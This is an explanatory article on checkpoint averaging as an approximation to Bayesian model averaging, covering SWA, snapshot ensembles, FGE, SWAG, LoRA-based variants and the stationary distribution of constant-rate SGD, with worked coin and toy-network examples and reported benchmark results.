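# Checkpoint averaging as an approximation to Bayesian model averaging, and what it shows about generalisation

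## What are checkpoint averaging and Bayesian model averaging?

Checkpoint averaging combines several states of one neural network, saved at different points in its training, into a single predictor. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a statistical method for making predictions when several hypotheses fit the data. It averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its probability given the data. Exact BMA requires far too much computation for a network of useful size. Checkpoint averaging requires little, and developers of large models use it routinely. One explanation for its success is that it roughly approximates BMA.

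### Training and its checkpoints

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Given an input x, such as a photograph, it typically computes a probability for each possible answer y. A choice of values for all the weights is a point w in a space with one dimension per weight, often millions or billions in total. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network with weights w fits its training data, and training is a search for a point where the loss is low.

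The standard search method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step picks a small random batch of training examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − α ∇L_batch(w)

The learning rate α sets the length of each step. Batch gradients point in the right direction on average, but each one has some error, so the weights fluctuate as the loss falls. At a high constant learning rate, they keep moving around a region of low loss without converging, so most training runs lower the rate towards the end. A run's trajectory is the sequence of weights it passes through, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in that sequence.

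There are two ways to combine checkpoints. Weight averaging takes the mean of their weights and produces one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single checkpoint. Prediction averaging runs every checkpoint on the input and takes the mean of their output probabilities, so ten checkpoints need ten times as much compute at prediction time. Developers of large language models mostly use weight averaging. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the released base version of the language model A.X K2 is a weighted mean of its last six checkpoints, saved 25 training steps apart, in which more recent checkpoints count for more.

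A network with averaged weights may not compute anything sensible. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = v·tanh(u·x) computes the same function at (v, u) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because the two minus signs cancel. The mean of these settings is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input. Averaging the predictions instead would have left the function unchanged.

What saves it in practice is that late checkpoints of one run usually lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, use a standard test for whether a straight line between two solutions stays low. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line between them minus the mean of the losses at its ends:

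max over λ in [0, 1] of L((1−λ)w_A + λw_B) − ½(L(w_A) + L(w_B))

The toy network has a large barrier between its two good settings, but nearby checkpoints generally have almost no barrier between them. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) found that the weights produced by stochastic weight averaging (SWA) were in the basin that ordinary SGD had reached, but in a flatter part of it.

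### Predicting with every hypothesis

In the Bayesian treatment of a network, each setting of the weights is a hypothesis. The prior p(w) states how plausible that setting is before any data; a common choice is a broad bell curve around zero. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the training data D. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the plausibility of w once the data are in:

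p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D), the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. To predict the answer y for a new input x, BMA adds up the predictions of all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, point out that this equation is uncontroversial because it follows from the sum and product rules of probability. Researchers disagree about which prior and likelihood to use and how to compute the integral.

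We can illustrate the whole procedure with a coin, using three hypotheses instead of a continuum. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each equally likely beforehand, and four tosses land HHHT. A coin with chance h of heads produces that sequence with probability h³(1−h).

| Chance of heads | Likelihood of HHHT | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0064 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.36 |
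| 0.8 | 0.1024 | 0.60 |

The equal priors cancel, so each hypothesis's posterior probability is its likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods, 0.1713. BMA then predicts heads on the next toss with probability 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.8, or about 0.67. Using only the most probable hypothesis gives 0.80. The difference comes mostly from the fair coin, which four tosses have not ruled out. After forty tosses with thirty heads, the posterior probability of 0.8 would exceed 0.99 and the two predictions would nearly coincide. So averaging matters when several hypotheses remain plausible given the data. Wilson and Izmailov argue that this is usually the case for neural networks, because the training data determine so few of the weights.

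Many Bayesian experiments with networks adjust the posterior by a temperature T. The tempered posterior raises the likelihood to the power 1/T:

p_T(w|D) ∝ p(D|w)^(1/T) p(w)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. Below 1 it is called "cold" and gives the data more weight. With T = 0.5 the coin's likelihoods are squared, as if the same four tosses had happened twice. The posterior becomes roughly 0.003, 0.27 and 0.73, and the prediction rises to about 0.72. As T approaches zero, the prediction goes to 0.80, which is that of the single best hypothesis. At T = 2 it falls to 0.61. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, also raise the prior to the power 1/T. This makes no difference when the priors are equal, as they are for the coin.

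### From the loss to the posterior

The vocabulary of training translates into the vocabulary of Bayes. For n training examples, Wenzel and colleagues write the loss as

L(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i|x_i,w) − (1/n) log p(w)

The sum penalises bad fit, and the last term penalises weights with low prior density. Multiplying L(w) by −n and exponentiating gives the likelihood times the prior, so the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL(w)), and the point of lowest loss has the highest posterior density. Ordinary training looks for that point and uses it alone to predict, which is equivalent to answering 0.80 for the coin.

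Most of the probability may not be near the densest point, though. With 50,000 training examples, a difference of 0.001 in the loss changes the density by a factor of e^50, about 5 × 10^21. But a region that is 10 per cent wider in each of 1,000 directions has about 10^41 times the volume, so it can easily outweigh a slightly deeper but narrower one. Wilson and Izmailov use this kind of reasoning to argue that wide, flat regions dominate the Bayesian average.

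No one can evaluate the integral exactly for a realistic network; as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note, the posterior is intractable for all but the simplest cases. The usual substitute is to draw J settings w_1, …, w_J from the posterior and take a plain mean:

p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/J) Σ p(y|x,w_j)

Ten draws from the posterior for the coin might give 0.8 six times and 0.5 four times, which average 0.68. Each draw counts equally because the posterior already determines how likely each hypothesis is to be drawn.

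This formula has the same form as prediction averaging over checkpoints, which is where the Bayesian explanation starts. But the w_j in the formula are samples from the posterior, while checkpoints come from an optimiser. A plain mean over checkpoints is therefore a sampling estimate of BMA only if training visits different regions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, which the SGD update rule doesn't guarantee.

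Weight averaging is a further step away from Bayesian model averaging. For the coin, the mean of the hypotheses equals the mean of their predictions, because each hypothesis is a prediction. For a network, the output of the averaged weights generally differs from the average of the checkpoints' outputs, as the toy example showed. The two are close only when the checkpoints are so near each other that the outputs change almost linearly between them.

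### Weights and functions

Real networks have duplicate settings too, as the toy network does. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. With tanh units, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged. In *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) calculate that almost every setting of a single hidden layer of 128 tanh units has at least 1.31 × 10^254 equivalent versions. For ResNet50, a widely used image network, Ainsworth and colleagues count 10^55109 permutations that leave the function unchanged.

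A posterior over weights is therefore different from a posterior over functions. The probability of a group of functions is the total posterior probability of all the weight settings that compute them. Predictions depend on the weights only through the function, so BMA gives the same answer whether it averages over weights or functions. Wiese and colleagues prove that, for the symmetries they study and for commonly used priors, one representative from each set of equivalent settings is enough to recover the full prediction, so a sampler does not have to visit 10^254 equivalent copies.

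Some redundancy does not cancel. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output, so functions that the network can represent with some units unused occupy extra room in weight space. Some functions therefore have more prior probability than others, even if the prior over weights looks featureless.

Distance in weight space is therefore a poor guide to how much the functions computed by different checkpoints vary. Two checkpoints can be far apart and still compute the same function, so that the second adds nothing to the average. Wilson and Izmailov argue that, for BMA in general, parameter settings that give similar functions are largely redundant, and a good approximation needs functions that disagree where the data allow it.

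### Judging a probability

Accuracy, the share of top answers that are right, ignores how confident the network was. Two other measures take confidence into account.

Negative log likelihood (NLL) is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, summed or averaged over test examples. Lower is better, and confident errors raise it sharply. If the next toss of the coin is tails, the BMA prediction scores 1.10 and the single best hypothesis scores 1.61. If it is heads, BMA scores 0.40 and the single hypothesis scores 0.22. Averaged over the two outcomes at the probabilities that BMA assigns, the scores are 0.64 for BMA and 0.68 for the single hypothesis. BMA's average is better by construction, provided that the three kinds of coin really are equally common. If the prior is bad, BMA is no longer guaranteed to score better.

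A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a forecaster who always reports the long-run average is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one case from another. NLL also rewards predictions that make this distinction.

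Test error and test NLL can move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. During part of the training, its test error fell from 29 to 27 per cent while its test NLL got worse, because the network was becoming too confident in its wrong answers.

Wilson and Izmailov blame such overconfidence on choosing one setting of the weights and ignoring the rest. The coin example fits this explanation, since 0.80 is overconfident and 0.67 is not. Real networks fit it less well. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families of image networks are both accurate and well calibrated. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the base version of the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B has a calibration error of only 0.018, which rises to 0.262 after the further training that turns it into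 an assistant. Both versions use a single setting of the weights. Using one setting may contribute to overconfidence, but it does not make it inevitable.

### Two claims to keep apart

Evidence that averaging checkpoints improves predictions is easy to mistake for evidence that it does so because it approximates Bayesian model averaging (BMA), which is a separate claim.

The improvement is well supported, though often small. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested weight averaging on seven tasks, from speech recognition to medical imaging. Averaged weights reached the target score in 78 per cent of the usual number of steps. With the same training budget, they improved the final score slightly but consistently. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, studied a language model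 with 13 billion weights whose test scores fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. Weight averaging steadied the scores and, in one setting, raised the overall result from 0.477 to 0.483. A majority vote among checkpoints, which is similar to prediction averaging but cruder, also helped on many of the multiple-choice tasks. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tried several averages at the end of training and reported only that small gains in German were possible.

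The improvement from checkpoint averaging can be explained without Bayesian model averaging. The A.X K2 developers attribute it to lower variance and a flatter region of the loss, and Ajroldi and colleagues find that averaging behaves much like lowering the learning rate early. An average that only cancelled the noise from SGD would also score better than the checkpoints it combines. The Bayesian explanation matters more than the improvement itself because it would also bear on double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow, and on PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees about the average error of models drawn from a distribution.

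The explanation has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the trajectory samples the posterior, so checkpoints appear in the right proportions. Wilson and Izmailov defend a weaker version for ensembles of separately trained networks, in which the averaged prediction only needs to be close to the BMA integral. A few well-chosen solutions might achieve this without being posterior samples. Testing the strong version requires comparing checkpoints with the posterior, while testing the weak one only requires comparing predictions with those of exact BMA. A better test score doesn't show that the predictions are close, since a method can beat a single network and still be far from the exact Bayesian answer.

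## How is an ensemble built from a single training run?

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that start from different random weights, so each extra member requires another training run. Single-run methods instead take their members from one training trajectory, but it is difficult to get enough variety among them. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) explains that late checkpoints predict well but resemble each other, and that the much more varied early ones predict poorly.

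### Averaging predictions

The simplest method leaves training unchanged. In *Checkpoint Ensembles*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2017) save the network after every epoch (one pass through the training data), rank the checkpoints by their score on validation data, and average the predictions of the best ones, up to 15 in their experiments. They tested small networks over a wide range of learning rates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaging raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points over the common practice of keeping only the best-scoring checkpoint. An ensemble of five separate runs raised it by about 4, but with each method at its best learning rate, the five runs took 280 epochs together and the checkpoint ensemble took 50.

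Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, use the learning rate to make the members more varied. They divide a run of T steps into M cycles. Within each cycle the learning rate falls from α₀ almost to zero along half a cosine wave:

α(t) = (α₀/2) · [cos(π · mod(t−1, ⌈T/M⌉) / ⌈T/M⌉) + 1]

By the end of a cycle, the weights have settled in a region of low loss, and the method saves them as a snapshot. The learning rate then jumps back to α₀, which pushes the weights out of that region, and the next cycle begins. At test time, the method averages the predictions of the last few snapshots.

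With six cycles of 50 epochs, a 100-layer image network reached 17.41 per cent error on CIFAR-100, against 19.25 per cent for a single network with the same training budget. Six evenly spaced checkpoints from an ordinary run gave 19.30 per cent, so averaging alone didn't produce the gain. Six networks each trained from scratch for 50 epochs gave 18.38 per cent, probably because 50 epochs were too few for a network of that size. The cycles therefore provide variety without restarting training from scratch, but they can be too short. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, two cycles cut the error from 24.01 to 23.33 per cent, while three cycles in the same 90 epochs only cut it to 23.96.

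Whether snapshots come from different basins matters for the Bayesian explanation, since samples from one basin leave out the rest of the posterior. Huang and colleagues measured the test error along straight lines from the earlier snapshots to the last one. The error spiked on most lines, which suggests separate basins. However, Gillis and Trappenberg write that snapshots typically remain in the same basin. The answer may depend on how far the restarts push the weights. Huang's group ran the interpolation test with a restart learning rate of 0.2, the higher of the two they tried.

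Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) report in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* that smaller jumps can also give useful variety. They first looked at pairs of independently trained networks. Halfway along the straight line between two of them, the error on CIFAR-10 rose as high as 90 per cent, which is no better than guessing. But they also found paths with a single bend along which the loss stayed nearly constant. Ensembling the first network with one 40 per cent of the way along such a path worked as well as ensembling it with the network at the far end.

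Fast geometric ensembling (FGE) collects ensemble members by taking small steps through weight space. It trains the network normally for about 80 per cent of the budget, then lowers and raises the learning rate in cycles of two to four epochs and saves a checkpoint at each low point. For a 164-layer residual network (ResNet-164), successive checkpoints were about 7 units apart in weight space, compared with about 40 for snapshot ensembling. Within the compute budget of one training run, FGE had an error of 20.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.9 for snapshot ensembling and 21.5 for a single network. Two FGE members disagreed on 14.6 per cent of the test images, compared with 20.0 per cent for two independently trained networks. FGE makes up for this lower diversity by using many members, since one run yields between 6 and 22.

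These rankings do not always hold. *Boost Neural Networks by Checkpoints* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods using the same amount of training. On CIFAR-100 with a 110-layer network, snapshots had an error of 24.27 per cent and FGE 26.21 per cent. On ImageNet, with a stronger network, snapshots had an error of 19.16 per cent and FGE 18.68 per cent, both worse than the 18.30 per cent of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated high learning rates can destabilise a run when training is limited. Their alternative keeps the ordinary learning rate and gives more weight to the training examples that the latest checkpoint got wrong, which pushes the network towards a new solution. This cut the ImageNet error to 17.55 per cent. But each checkpoint then comes from training on a different loss, so the checkpoints cannot all be samples from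 a single posterior.

Picking members by accuracy can also be a mistake. *Trajectory ensembling for fine tuning* (2022) studies fine-tuning, in which a trained network learns a new task. Averaging the predictions of checkpoints from one unmodified run brought significant gains. The most accurate checkpoints were not necessarily the important ones, and relatively inaccurate checkpoints with low loss were vital. One possible reason is that the network becomes overconfident late in fine-tuning. When probabilities are averaged, one nearly certain but wrong member can outweigh several less certain ones.

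But overconfidence is probably not the whole explanation. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by one constant, fitted on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. (This is not the temperature of a tempered posterior.) Temperature scaling should remove much of the overconfidence, yet the lowest-loss part of training still mattered most after the researchers applied it to the ensemble members. Mixing checkpoints from several independent runs added little. Fine-tuning runs usually share their starting weights, so combining them may add less variety.

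### Averaging weights

Weight averaging is older than modern deep learning. David Ruppert proposed it in 1988 for convex problems, in which the loss has no separate valleys, and Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky developed the theory in 1992. Polyak-Ruppert averaging keeps a running mean of all the weights that SGD visits:

w̄_n = w̄_(n−1) + (w_n − w̄_(n−1))/n

Averaging the weights from many training steps partly cancels the errors of individual steps. Polyak and Juditsky proved that this averaging gives the best possible rate of convergence among stochastic gradient methods. Their proof requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

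Neural network training more often uses an exponential moving average, which gradually forgets old weights:

w̄ ← βw̄ + (1−β)w

With β = 0.999, the average mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps. It performed about as well as the final weights in the image experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, where the learning rate fell towards the end as usual.

SWA uses a plain mean but keeps the learning rate high. In most of their experiments on small images, Izmailov and colleagues train normally for about three quarters of the budget, then hold the learning rate constant and add the weights to the mean once per epoch. A second version varies the learning rate in short cycles and adds the weights each time the rate reaches its lowest value. If the network has batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs using their mean and spread, SWA needs one more pass over the data to measure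 these statistics, because the network never ran with the averaged weights during training. Storing the running mean adds roughly 10 per cent to memory use during training.

On CIFAR-100, SWA raised the accuracy of ResNet-164 from 78.5 to 79.8 per cent with the same training budget, matching the FGE ensemble. With a wider network, SWA reached 81.5 per cent, compared with 80.8 for ordinary training and 82.3 for FGE. In a more extreme test, the learning rate stayed constant for all 300 epochs. The individual checkpoints stayed at about 65 per cent accuracy, but averaging their weights from epoch 140 onwards gave 81.7 per cent. SWA can therefore use checkpoints that predict badly, whereas snapshot ensembles and FGE lower the learning rate before each save because their members have to predict well.

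Izmailov and colleagues explain this with the geometry of high dimensions. If the checkpoints are draws from a d-dimensional Gaussian, almost all of them lie about √d standard deviations from the centre, or about 1,000 for a network with a million weights. The checkpoints form a thin shell, and their mean lies deep inside it. So even if the checkpoints were perfect posterior samples, the SWA solution would not be a typical sample. It can approximate BMA only if its predictions are close to the average prediction of the samples.

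### When can averaged weights replace averaged predictions?

Let f(w) be the probability that a network with weights w gives to one class for one input. Write w̄ for the mean of J checkpoints and Δ_j = w_j − w̄ for the deviation of checkpoint j. Expanding f around the mean gives

f(w_j) ≈ f(w̄) + ∇f(w̄)·Δ_j + ½ Δ_jᵀHΔ_j

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at w̄. Now average over the checkpoints. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the gradient term disappears:

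(1/J) Σ f(w_j) ≈ f(w̄) + (1/2J) Σ Δ_jᵀHΔ_j

The left side is prediction averaging, and f(w̄) is weight averaging. The gap between them is second order in the checkpoints' spread, while the difference between two checkpoints' predictions, ∇f(w̄)·(Δ_i − Δ_j), is generally first order. If the checkpoints move ten times closer together, their predictions differ by about a tenth as much, but the gap falls to about a hundredth. Sufficiently close checkpoints can therefore still disagree noticeably while the averaged weights reproduce their average prediction almost exactly.

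The approximation fails when the checkpoints are too far apart. For example, a network with two weights and output f = w1·w2 gives 1 at both (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), so averaging the predictions gives 1. But averaging the weights gives (1.25, 1.25), where the output is 1.56. The two settings deviate from this mean by (0.75, −0.75) and (−0.75, 0.75), so the second-order term is 0.75 × (−0.75) = −0.56, which accounts for the whole gap. The closer settings (1.1, 0.91) and (0.91, 1.1) also give about 1, and the output at their mean is off by only about 0.01.

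Real networks can also compute the same function with different weights. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it does not change the function.

Izmailov and colleagues measured this gap by running FGE for 20 epochs with ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. The class probabilities of consecutive members differed by 0.126 on average, measured as the length of the difference vector. The averaged network's probabilities differed from the FGE ensemble's by 0.079. The averaged network gave the same label as the ensemble for 95.3 per cent of test images, while consecutive members agreed on at most 87.3 per cent. The averaged weights therefore approximate the ensemble, but the remaining difference in probabilities is more than half the difference between consecutive members, so the second-order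 term is not negligible at the distances FGE covers.

Chen and colleagues found that averaging the weights of their best-scoring checkpoints lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 1.3 percentage points compared with the best single checkpoint, although averaging the predictions raised it by 2. On a collection of Reuters news articles, weight averaging helped slightly. Their training schedule did nothing to keep the checkpoints close together, so the second-order gap may have been large.

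### SWAG: drawing new networks from a Gaussian

SWA averages the checkpoints and discards their spread. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced SWAG in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. SWAG fits a Gaussian using both the mean and covariance of the checkpoints, treats it as an approximate posterior, and draws as many new networks from it as needed.

A full covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, which comes to 10^14 entries for a network with 10 million weights. SWAG stores a compressed version. Training starts from an already trained network and continues at a constant learning rate. After each epoch, the algorithm does the following:

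1. It updates the running mean of the weights, w̄.
2. It updates the running mean of their squares, s, separately for each weight.
3. It stores the deviation w_i − w̄_i of the current weights from the current running mean as a column of a matrix D, and drops the oldest column once there are more than K.

At the end, the variance of each weight is its mean square minus its squared mean, which gives the diagonal matrix Σ_diag = diag(s − w̄²). The last K deviations give a low-rank matrix that records which weights moved together, Σ_low = DDᵀ/(K−1). The fitted distribution is

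N(w̄, ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low))

Both matrices include the variance of each weight, so the factor ½ avoids counting it twice. To draw a network, SWAG takes two vectors of independent standard normal numbers, z₁ with one entry per weight and z₂ with K entries, and computes

w = w̄ + (1/√2) Σ_diag^(1/2) z₁ + (1/√(2(K−1))) D z₂

Suppose a network has two weights and its checkpoints are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The mean is (2, 2), and each weight has a variance of 0.67. The running means are (1, 3), (1.5, 2.5) and (2, 2), so the stored deviations are (0, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1). Σ_low has 0.625 on the diagonal and −0.625 off it, while Σ_diag has 0.67 on the diagonal and zero off it. The fitted Gaussian's covariance matrix is the average of the two, with variances of about 0.65 and a covariance of −0.31. In the original checkpoints, one weight always fell by as much as the other rose, a correlation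 of −1. In the Gaussian that SWAG fits, the correlation is only about −0.48, because the diagonal part treats the weights as independent.

SWAG stores K + 2 vectors of the same size as the network: the mean, the mean of squares and the K deviations. Maddox and colleagues use K = 20, which makes 22 vectors, though these don't have to be kept in GPU memory. Training takes hardly any more computation than SWA. Prediction takes a lot of computation, because they draw 30 networks, measure new batch normalisation statistics for each, and run them all on every input. The table compares these requirements with those of the other methods, using the settings from the experiments above.

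| Method | Stored vectors of weights | Networks run per input |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint ensemble | up to 15 | up to 15 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| FGE | 6 to 22 | 6 to 22 |
| Exponential moving average, SWA | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG | 22 | 30 |

The main benefit of SWAG is better probabilities. On CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues measured these test NLLs (lower is better):

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-164 | Wide ResNet |
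|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.73 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Averaged predictions of the raw checkpoints | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| SWA | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| SWAG | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

SWA and SWAG had nearly the same accuracy (80.2 and 79.9 per cent for ResNet-164), so SWAG's lower NLL comes from more appropriate confidence. Temperature scaling closes most of the NLL gap by adjusting a single number, without any Gaussian. SWAG has a clearer advantage when the test data differ from the training data. The wide network was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, a set of photographs with similar classes from a different source. Its NLL was 1.00 with SWA, 0.97 with temperature scaling and 0.87 with SWAG.

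SWAG also compares well with deep ensembles, given that it needs only one training run. With ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, SWAG had an NLL of 0.66, while an ensemble of three independently trained networks had 0.69 and an ensemble of five had 0.65. The three-network ensemble was more accurate than SWAG, though, at 82.1 per cent. Combining three SWAG runs, the idea behind MultiSWAG, lowered NLL to 0.62.

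The raw checkpoints' performance is a problem for the strong version of the Bayesian explanation. If the checkpoints were already fair samples from the posterior, averaging their predictions would estimate BMA directly, and fitting a Gaussian to them could add little except extra samples. Yet on the two larger networks, SWAG and SWA both did much better than the checkpoints they were built from, although the raw checkpoints did better on VGG-16. The width of the Gaussian also depends on the learning rate, which does not affect the true posterior, and Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing that rate by performance on validation data. SWAG can therefore predict well even if its Gaussian does not match the posterior.

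### SWAG for fine-tuning language models

SWAG with K = 20 would store 154 billion numbers for a language model with seven billion weights. Recent work therefore applies it to a small set of new weights learned during fine-tuning. These usually come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction AB, where A is tall and thin and B is short and wide. LoRA-SWAG, a method from 2024, fits the Gaussian to the entries of A and B.

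Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, shrink the problem further. They build on LoRA-XS, a method from 2024 that computes A and B once from the original weights, freezes them, and learns only a small square matrix R between them:

W = W₀ + ARB

Three of the researchers first combined this method with SWAG in 2025. The Gaussian then describes only the entries of R. For RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with eight rows in R and K = 10, this means storing 74,000 numbers instead of the 9.4 million needed for LoRA-SWAG. On four language-understanding tasks, Dubovik and colleagues report consistently lower calibration error and NLL than with standard LoRA. As few as two stored deviations were often enough, but results got markedly worse when the researchers dropped the low-rank part and treated the entries of R as independent.

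The results were more mixed for LLaMA2-7B, which has seven billion weights. On ARC-E, a set of easier science questions, SWAG cut calibration error from 0.141 to 0.051 and left accuracy almost unchanged. On the harder ARC-C questions, it cut the error only from 0.299 to 0.205. The researchers also tried a Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss instead of the trajectory. With an R of the same size, it cut the error on ARC-C from 0.233 to 0.079 and stored fewer numbers. Both methods place a Gaussian over the entries of R, so SWAG's weaker result on ARC-C probably comes from estimating the Gaussian's mean and covariance from checkpoints, rather than from using a Gaussian.

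## When does stochastic gradient descent sample from a Bayesian posterior?

SWAG estimates the posterior's width from the spread of late checkpoints. The theory behind this comes from *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017). They worked out how the weights spread when SGD runs at a constant learning rate, and how to tune SGD so that this spread comes close to the posterior.

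At a constant learning rate, the weights end up wandering around a minimum of the loss. Eventually, the probability of finding them in any given region stops changing and no longer depends on where the run started. These probabilities make up the stationary distribution. Checkpoints from this phase are draws from it, though those saved close together are similar. The strong version of the Bayesian explanation therefore holds if the stationary distribution equals the posterior.

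### Deriving the stationary distribution

Mandt and colleagues write ε for the learning rate, N for the number of training examples, S for the batch size and D for the number of weights. It is convenient to measure the weights w from the minimum, so that the minimum lies at w = 0. The derivation needs four assumptions:

1. The error in a batch gradient is Gaussian with covariance C/S, where C is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The central limit theorem supports this, since a batch gradient is a mean over S examples.
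2. C is the same everywhere the weights wander, so it is a constant matrix, C = BBᵀ.
3. The steps are small enough for a continuous process to approximate them.
4. The loss is a quadratic bowl, L(w) = ½wᵀAw, where A is the matrix of second derivatives and the curvature is positive in every direction.

The gradient of this loss is Aw, so one step of SGD is

w ← w − εAw + (ε/√S) Bz

where z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. In continuous time this becomes

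dw = −εAw dt + (ε/√S) B dW

where W is a continuous random walk. This is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which also describes a particle on a spring in a warm fluid. A force pulls the particle towards the centre, more strongly the further away it is, while random kicks push it around. The stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum.

To find its covariance Σ, we can follow one step. If the weights have covariance Σ before the step, then afterwards they have

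Σ − ε(AΣ + ΣA) + ε²AΣA + (ε²/S)BBᵀ

In the stationary phase the two must be equal. The term ε²AΣA is negligible when ε is small, because Σ itself shrinks with ε. Dropping it leaves

ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S) BBᵀ

For a single weight with curvature a and gradient variance b², this gives a variance of εb²/(2Sa). A higher learning rate increases the variance, while a larger batch or higher curvature reduces it. The small-step approximation is accurate at moderate learning rates. A theorem in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) shows that the exact variance for one weight is larger by a factor of 2/(2 − εa). It is about 5 per cent larger when εa = 0.1 and twice as large when εa = 1.

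The posterior is proportional to exp(−NL(w)), which for a quadratic loss is a Gaussian with covariance A⁻¹/N. For a single weight its variance is 1/(Na), and SGD matches this exactly if ε = 2S/(Nb²). With many weights, though, if the amount of noise differs between directions, no single learning rate can match the posterior in all of them.

### The best learning rate and the exact match

Mandt and colleagues choose the rate that minimises the KL divergence from SGD's distribution q to the posterior p. For two Gaussians with the same mean it is

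KL(q‖p) = ½[N·Tr(AΣ) − log|NA| − log|Σ| − D]

where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the bars denote determinants. Taking the trace of the covariance equation gives Tr(AΣ) = (ε/2S)·Tr(BBᵀ). And because Σ is proportional to ε/S, log|Σ| equals D·log(ε/S) plus a constant. The parts of the divergence that depend on ε are therefore

(εN/4S)·Tr(BBᵀ) − (D/2)·log(ε/S)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best constant rate:

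ε* = 2 (S/N) · D/Tr(BBᵀ)

The match becomes exact if a matrix H, called a preconditioner, replaces the single learning rate, so that the step is w ← w − Hĝ, where ĝ is the batch gradient. The right choice is

H* = (2S/N)(BBᵀ)⁻¹

With a preconditioner H, the covariance equation becomes HAΣ + ΣAH = (1/S)HBBᵀH. Σ = A⁻¹/N solves this equation when H = H*, because both sides then equal (2/N)H. The preconditioner shortens the steps where the gradients are noisy and lengthens them where they are less noisy. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, changes only the overall scale of Σ.

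Mandt and colleagues tested this on small regression problems, where they could approximate the posterior accurately. They used linear regression to predict wine ratings (4,898 examples) and a property of proteins (45,730), and logistic regression to recognise skin in images (245,057). The table gives the KL divergence between each sampler's draws and the posterior, where a lower value means a closer match.

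| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, best constant rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| Langevin dynamics with batch gradients | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

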